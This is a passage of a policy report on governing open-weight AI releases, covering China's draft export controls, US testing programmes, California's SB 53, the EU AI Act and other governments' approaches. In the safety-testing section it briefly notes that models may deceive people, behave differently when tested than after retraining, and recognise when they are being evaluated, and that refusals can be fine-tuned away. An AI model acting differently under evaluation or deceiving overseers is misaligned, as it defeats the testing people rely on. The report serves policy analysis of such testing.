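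The temporary registration rule is less clear about open-weight releases. An open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. But the form also includes questions about the recipient, and a developer that posts a model on Hugging Face does not know who will download it.

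A developer might also upload the weights to a Chinese website first. If someone else then copied them to Hugging Face, the technology would already be public by the time it left China. But the ministry could treat any public upload as an export, because foreigners can download from Chinese sites too. Until it publishes guidance, a cautious developer would register before uploading.

Whether uploading counts as exporting matters more for prohibited technology, because automatic licences are available only for restricted technology. If it does count, nobody in China could lawfully be the first to publish a prohibited hacking tool. Once someone had published it, the export controls would no longer apply to it.

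### Releases since the announcement

The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still calls the new entries proposed. It was published on 3 December, but its description of the consultation suggests the firm wrote it earlier. Registration remains compulsory until a final catalogue replaces that requirement.

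Large releases continued after the announcement. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models answer more quickly and cheaply. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because the entry on large models includes methods of speeding up their use, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that led OpenRouter's usage ranking at the time. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3 and so well above the size threshold. Developers could therefore still publish such models during the registration period, though it is unclear from the release whether Moonshot registered first.

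ChinaTalk argues that companies have a reason to publish weights before the rules become final, since public weights will then be exempt. Moonshot's timing is weak evidence of a rush, because it waited a day longer to publish K3.1 Pro's weights than K3's.

In November, Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking abilities, which fits the draft's concern with hacking tools. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship model is harder to interpret, because the company had kept some large models closed before the draft appeared.

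### What foreign users stand to lose

Foreigners who have already downloaded Chinese weights would lose nothing at first. They risk losing access to later models, and that risk will grow as models get larger. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so a fixed threshold of 2 trillion could soon cover most Chinese flagship models. The ministry says it will remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but has not said how often it will raise the limits.

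Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. Suppose a bank in Mumbai runs DeepSeek's current model on its own servers, and Beijing delays the release of the next model's weights. The bank could keep the old model, use the new one through DeepSeek's API, which would send its data to China, or switch to another developer. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. Switching to the American model would set the bank back about three months, and it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests.

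The rules could sooner affect companies that want technology beyond the published weights. For example, a foreign hospital might pay a Chinese developer to install an unpublished model on its premises, or a research partner might need the training code. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) advises companies negotiating such deals to work out which rights they could lawfully deliver, and when.

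Beijing may also treat countries differently. The Commerce Ministry has promised more help with exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Anyone can download public weights, so to favour members the ministry would have to withhold a model from public release and let its developer supply chosen governments or companies privately.

Colville thinks officials mainly want to monitor exports, but warns that they could later use the licences to delay or block releases. The Commerce Ministry did something similar with rare earths in 2025, when its slow handling of licences severely disrupted foreign supplies. A halt to new weights would hurt more gradually than a shortage of rare earths, which factories use up, because users could keep running the models they already had. In a long halt, Beijing would also lose the foreign developers and influence that led it to support open weights.

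## Safety testing before release

Requiring an export licence lets officials stop a model before anyone can download it, but they still need to know whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others want developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. The American government began a voluntary testing programme in 2026. It left out open-weight models, even though releasing a dangerous one is the hardest mistake to correct.

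### What the tests would look for

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for three kinds of risk. Cyber tests measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. Biological tests measure how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Alignment tests check whether it deceives people or pursues a task in ways they would not accept. Amodei pointed to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

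Suppose a finished model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 dangerous virology questions, and to 60 after someone fine-tunes away its refusals. The higher figure matters more if the model is open-weight, because anyone can produce the unprotected version. Customers of a closed model can reach only the protected version, so the lower figure matters more there, along with evidence on how well the provider's filters and bans work.

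Testers of an open model have to attack it. In the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues want testers to have full access to the weights and to try fine-tuning, direct edits and merging with other models. Ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum that a model can do when misused. Testers should also connect the model to search engines and other tools, since users will.

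Alignment results are harder to apply to altered copies of the tested model, because a model may behave honestly in a test and differently after someone else has retrained it. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

If a developer wrongly judges a model safe and releases its weights, it cannot undo the release. Wrongly holding the model back delays users and defenders, but the developer can still publish it later. This is a good reason to set a lower danger threshold for open weights, though a weaker one when an equally strong model is already available for download.

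### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to create secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

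The order does not mention biological or alignment tests, so it covers only one of Amodei's three risks. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

That made the programme seem less voluntary. Some industry representatives thought it risky to release a model without the review, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The government had already been widening its testing. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

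Officials presented the finished framework to large AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. During a review, a company has to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials asked for near-final models.

OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, having rated it a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot check his assessment.

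The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1.

### Whose open models the White House left out

News organisations differed in how they described which models the August exclusion covered. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials would not test Chinese open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that American open-weight models were exempt. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reported that the programme would exclude all open-weight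 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama.

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. This excludes all open-weight models, whichever country they come from. The framework also says that it does not restrict open models after release.

The published order does not mention open weights, and the White House did not explain their exclusion from testing when it became known. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models. That fits what the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said at a conference the same day. He wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), but he did not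 explain why the government would not test open models.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding them. On 12 August WIRED reported, citing a White House official, that the programme would include open models once they matched systems such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. Four days later, the Russian technology site iXBT noted that this was still a plan, with no published text or thresholds.

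Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, may now have reached that level. By Raschka's measure, it matched the best closed model as of 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Raschka measured general ability, not the hacking ability that the order is about. Only the NSA's secret tests could show whether Ergo qualifies.

### What California requires of open developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning they do later. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, including its intended uses and any restrictions.

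Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role for outside evaluators. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

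SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, which describes an open release well. But it lets the developer choose the tests, so a company can comply without testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Developers also do not need the state's approval to release a model.

The computing threshold also leaves out most open-weight models. The largest Chinese training runs appear to have stayed well below it, so Kimi K3 probably falls outside the act. The act probably also excludes a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, unless the company's own training reaches the threshold.

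OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* wants Congress to build a national law on SB 53 and similar acts in New York and Illinois.

### Plans for a federal law

Congress has not yet settled on a law for testing AI models before release. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. In August five Democratic senators asked the president to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models.

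Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

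The court test, which requires imminent harm, suits closed models better than open ones. Before an open model is published, nobody outside the company is using it, and the harm may come months later, after someone has retrained it, so a judge might not call the harm imminent. Once it is imminent, people will have copies, and an order against the developer won't remove them. A law that covers open weights needs a standard based on what an altered model could do.

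In November Amodei set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Blocking training would work equally well for open and closed models because it happens before there are finished weights to publish. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would not affect what outsiders can download.

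| Measure | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | In use, voluntary |
| SB 53 | The developer, with outside help if it chooses | Nobody | In force |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Draft |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, during training | Proposal |

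### A framework written for open weights

Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) tries to adapt testing to models that a developer cannot recall. It has six stages and applies only to open-weight models near the frontier.

In the first stage, the developer identifies how publication could lead to misuse or accidents. The framework is narrower than Amodei's proposal because it leaves out loss of human control. Its writers found no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release does.

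The developer then sets two kinds of threshold: red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. It sets them by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do without safeguards and how well society could cope. Potential misusers range from ordinary people using published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. The developer cannot consider these groups separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. The framework gives no formula for combining these judgements, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

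The third stage is analysis. Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to grow with the model's size. Before release, the developer attacks the model as a well-equipped misuser would and compares the result with tools people already have. A model more capable than the best closed models needs an outside audit and the most intensive tests, while one far less capable needs only simple checks. After release, the developer can monitor public copies and look for similar misuse on closed services.

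In the fourth stage, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model in full, provided that the altered versions others are likely to make are also acceptable. A yellow model needs more protection and a restricted or gradual release. The developer holds back a red model until it passes a new assessment.

The fifth stage, mitigation, relies mostly on steps taken before release, such as filtering the training data. After release, hosts and model libraries have to handle some of the mitigation, for instance by checking who their customers are. The last stage, governance, covers internal review, emergency plans and clear duties for companies that adapt or host the model. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone alters a published model to cause harm.

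Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a gradual release. In August 2026 the company let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened wider access, and published the weights after finishing its evaluations. A gradual release gives testers a chance to find a reason to stop it and defenders time to prepare. But once the weights are published, the risk is the same as if Z.ai had published them on the first day, except for whatever people fixed in between.

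Z.ai helped write the framework and applies it to its own models. Nobody outside the company can change a model's rating from green to red. The framework is more useful as a list of what a competent test of open weights should include than as a guarantee that a developer with a product to launch will act on the results.

### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, calls for outsiders to have a larger role. Written in July 2025 and posted online in February 2026, it proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on evidence of its safety. It illustrates the present disorder with a case from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because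 general tests do not measure a model's ability to help people make such weapons.

Public safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could present a "safety case", a structured argument that a release is safe, with evidence for each claim. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model was above the danger threshold but valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents them from copying it. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

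A sandbox keeps a model's weights under the developer's control, while vetted downloads rely on every recipient to keep them safe. Meta gave the weights of the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Vetted downloads may be reasonable when a leak would be tolerable, but if a model could help start a pandemic, researchers should work in the sandbox, even though it limits which experiments they can run.

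### Objections and replies

Testing could cost small publishers more than large ones, relative to their income. Running a test can be fairly cheap, as AISI's hacking trials showed, but hostile fine-tuning of a very large model costs much more, and few small companies employ people who can assess biological weapons risks. SB 53 addresses this burden with a revenue threshold, and Amodei with a capability threshold. Revenue is easy to measure, but a small company can publish a dangerous model. A capability threshold with publicly funded testing would be fairer.

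David Sacks argues that testing would protect incumbents. He calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison favours Kahn's argument, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei's reply that Anthropic favours rules exempting smaller companies and less capable models is more relevant.

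The secrecy of the August framework is better evidence for Sacks's concern. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds or its list of trusted partners, while the largest companies had attended the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this case and notes that open-source developers largely missed the preview. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the tests may need to be secret, but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. Publishing the procedure would remove the incumbents' advantage without helping anyone cheat on the tests.

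Cairncross objects that regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its process. A fixed computing threshold does become outdated. Kimi K3, for example, probably falls outside SB 53. Under the act, California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates every year. The June order handles this better by letting the NSA revise a threshold based on what a model can do, although someone must test a model at least briefly to find out whether it needs the full test.

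Testers cannot anticipate everything people will later add to a model. A model that passes in March might become dangerous in June if someone connects it to a better hacking tool or finds a new way to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any important change to a model's training, tools or form of release. Once the weights are published, developers can use a new test only to warn defenders. Testers therefore have to leave a margin for improvements they have not seen, and nobody knows how large it should be.

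Foreign developers can also ignore an American programme. It relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Strict or unpredictable rules at home could help Chinese developers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators warned that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

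Governments can test Chinese weights without permission once they are public, as AISI and CAISI have done, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. China's draft export licences could let Beijing hold back a model that failed a test, and Z.ai's part in the framework suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the case for testing. But neither the draft licences nor Z.ai's involvement commits China to blocking a model that fails.

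## European Union rules for open models, and the choices of other countries

The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose AI models, whereas Washington's tests are voluntary and China's rules on export licences are still in draft. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from some of its paperwork, but not if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Governments elsewhere, including those of Singapore and South Korea, mostly want models that work in their own languages and run on their own machines, so that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

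### Which duties an open model escapes

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

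Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation for officials, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and do not need a representative. The Act justifies these exemptions on the grounds that such models help research and growth, and that outsiders can already examine the weights, the architecture and the instructions for use. The copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory because published weights reveal little about the training data.

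The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Publishing weights can reasonably replace documentation, since both give outsiders information about the model, but it cannot replace reducing risk, because the provider cannot withdraw a published model if something goes wrong.

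| Model | Documentation | Copyright policy and data summary | EU representative, if the provider is abroad | Risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source, no systemic risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any other licence, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systemic risk, any licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in California's law and China's draft, so it covers more open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably one of them. It uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At six operations per active parameter for each token, training it on about 16 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its much smaller Qwen3 models.

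According to Pinsent Masons, a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the office may hear about an open-weight model before anyone can download it. But the Act doesn't require official approval before release.

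Some of the risk duties suit closed models better. The Commission considers the theft of a model's weights a serious incident that the provider must report, but an open-weight developer makes its weights available to everyone. The developer must also report other serious incidents involving its model, but it may never hear of those that happen on private copies.

### Which licences pass the Commission's test

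A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The developer may require credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same terms. It may also check users' identities for safety reasons, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.

The Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including allowing only non-commercial use, requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. A model also loses the exemption if its provider makes money from it, which includes charging for use above a certain scale but not selling optional support or a premium version.

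| Licence | Relevant terms | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek R1) | Keep the copyright notice | Passes |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | Large products must display the model's name | Probably passes, as a form of credit |
| Earlier Gemma terms | Google's list of banned uses, which it can change | Doubtful |
| Llama 4 | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users; no rights in multimodal models for EU-based developers | Fails |
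| Kimi K3 | Agreement needed for model-access businesses above $20 million in revenue | Fails |

These results come from applying the guidelines to the licence texts, not from Commission rulings. The Llama 4 and K3 cases are fairly clear. Meta's user limit closely matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Moonshot's revenue clause, which Willison quotes in full, requires a separate commercial agreement for one kind of business.

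Gemma's older terms are harder to judge. The Commission accepts bans on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the bans are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on weapons development would probably qualify. But Google's list of banned uses also covered content that infringes other people's rights, and Google could rewrite the list at any time, which makes it hard to call objective.

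The Commission's standard is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's. It doesn't require developers to publish their training code or a detailed account of their data, so DeepSeek R1 can qualify. It also allows developers to ban some dangerous uses.

A release that fails the test can still be legal, but if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its provider has more paperwork and needs a representative in the EU. The licence probably makes no difference for K3, because providers of models with systemic risk have all the duties anyway.

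### When a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A hospital in Lyon that fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 on a billion tokens of medical notes would not become a provider. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hospital's limit would be a third of that, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Its fine-tuning would take about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the limit.

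If a company can neither find out nor estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. A company that passes its limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on all the risk duties. Cursor, for example, would have become a provider in Europe if its further training of Kimi K2.5 had used more than a third as much computing as Moonshot used to train the original.

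The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this limit. Its measure spares ordinary businesses from duties they could hardly perform, but it is poorly suited to safeguards, because removing a model's refusals changes the risk a great deal and uses almost no computing. The one-third figure is only a guide, so the Commission could still treat someone who does this as a provider, provided it could identify them.

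### Developers with no European office

The Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. Uploading weights to a public library for download in the EU counts as supplying a model. The developer that uploads the weights is the provider, so Moonshot has the duties for K3, not Hugging Face, which stores them.

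A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding its model from the EU, including from products that other companies sell there. If one of those companies uses the model in a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider and may have to summarise training data it has never seen.

Meta excludes European developers from Llama 4, but people in the EU may still use products built with the models elsewhere. The exclusion is therefore probably too narrow to stop Meta from being the provider for those products under EU rules.

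Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and ask a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could be fined far more than 3% of its turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

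The Commission's enforcement powers are weaker against a foreign developer that has already published its weights. Moonshot could comply with a recall by deleting its own page, but existing copies would keep working. The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. A developer that sells API access to European customers has more reason to cooperate, because it could lose that income. Mistral, which is based in Paris, cannot ignore a fine, so uneven enforcement could leave European developers with the heaviest burden.

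### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

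TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not name. The copyright questions matter especially to open-weight developers because publishing weights does not exempt them from the data summary.

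Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Before August, its approach was very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small unit learn about models it has no time to test.

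Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must explain how else they comply, and the Commission says it may ask them for more information and more access to their models.

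Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). But the requests for information went out after the models were already in use, which is too late to stop an open release.

The EU also amended the Act in July 2026. The changes postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control, to December 2027 or later (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The open-source exemption remains in place.

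One amendment could still be a problem for open image generators. Since 2 December, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that lack reasonable measures to prevent users from creating sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to complete systems, not to weights alone. A developer that publishes a ready-to-run image generator would have to show that its measures are reasonable even though users can remove them.

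### What other governments want from open weights

In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two Claude models, which gave officials elsewhere a concrete reason to worry about relying on American services. Some had begun looking for alternatives long before. In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The same week, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The two positions are consistent, because documents sent to a model on an Indian server stay in India.

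Singapore's main concern was language. Large developers train mostly on English and Chinese, and their models are often weaker in languages such as Burmese, Malay and Tamil. AI Singapore, the national research programme, therefore adapts existing models for South-East Asia. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For a version released in November 2025, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 100 billion further tokens of regional text.

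That is about 0.3% of the text that Alibaba had used for Qwen3, so Singapore got a capable regional model for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Under the EU's one-third measure, Singapore would not count as the model's provider. The programme has moved between Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which suggests that a government can change suppliers without great difficulty. But it still depends on a foreign company to publish the next model.

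South Korea wants to avoid that dependence too. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because Naver's model used the weights of an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry's rule is useful because it makes sure that Korean engineers can train the next model themselves if foreign companies stop publishing. It did nothing to prevent a sudden cut-off, since Alibaba could not have withdrawn the weights Naver used.

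Developers who start from scratch can also design a model for their own language. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may split a Korean sentence into many small pieces, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers built their own tokenizer, which can treat several common words as one token. The model's training text came to 12.5 trillion tokens. With any of the other tokenizers in the comparison, it would have come to more than 15 trillion, at least a fifth more.

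Training a model from scratch costs far more than adapting Qwen, and the result may be weaker. Singapore's approach makes better sense for a small country as long as several foreign developers keep publishing open models. South Korea has large technology companies and its own memory-chip industry, so it can better afford to train its own models in case those developers stop. Virkkunen also wants Europe to develop its own models faster, so that it does not depend on American or Chinese ones.

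### Whether any international body could limit releases

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The article describes the organization as a way to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. The United States is not a member.

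The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and reports that the founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. These plans are about spreading AI, and China has announced no power for the organisation to bind its members or stop a model's release. Members that joined to get better access to models would have little reason to give it such a power.

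In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess the evidence on open weights, but it cannot prescribe policy in its reports.

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States and Russia belong to it, but China does not. Members decide by consensus, so Russia could block a new control. The shared rules also exempt technology already in the public domain.

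| Body or law | United States | China | What it could do about a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers its companies in the EU market | Covers its companies in the EU market | Order tests, fine the provider and seek a recall |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founding member | Encourage members to cooperate |
| UN panel and dialogue | UN member | UN member | Assess evidence and host talks |
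| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member | Not a member | Coordinate national controls on unpublished weights |

None of these bodies can currently impose a common limit on releases. The EU can set conditions for its own market, and developers that want European customers may apply them everywhere, but other developers can still publish models that don't meet them. An effective limit would require the United States and China to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to publish and how to test for them before a model is released. Other countries with capable developers, such as France and South Korea, would also have to accept it.

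Governments could most easily agree on a narrow limit, such as one on models that give substantial help with making a pandemic virus, since no government gains from that. A limit on models' hacking skills would be much harder to agree on, because governments use those skills themselves. Countries that rely on downloaded models would also be giving up tools for their own defence while the United States and China kept theirs.
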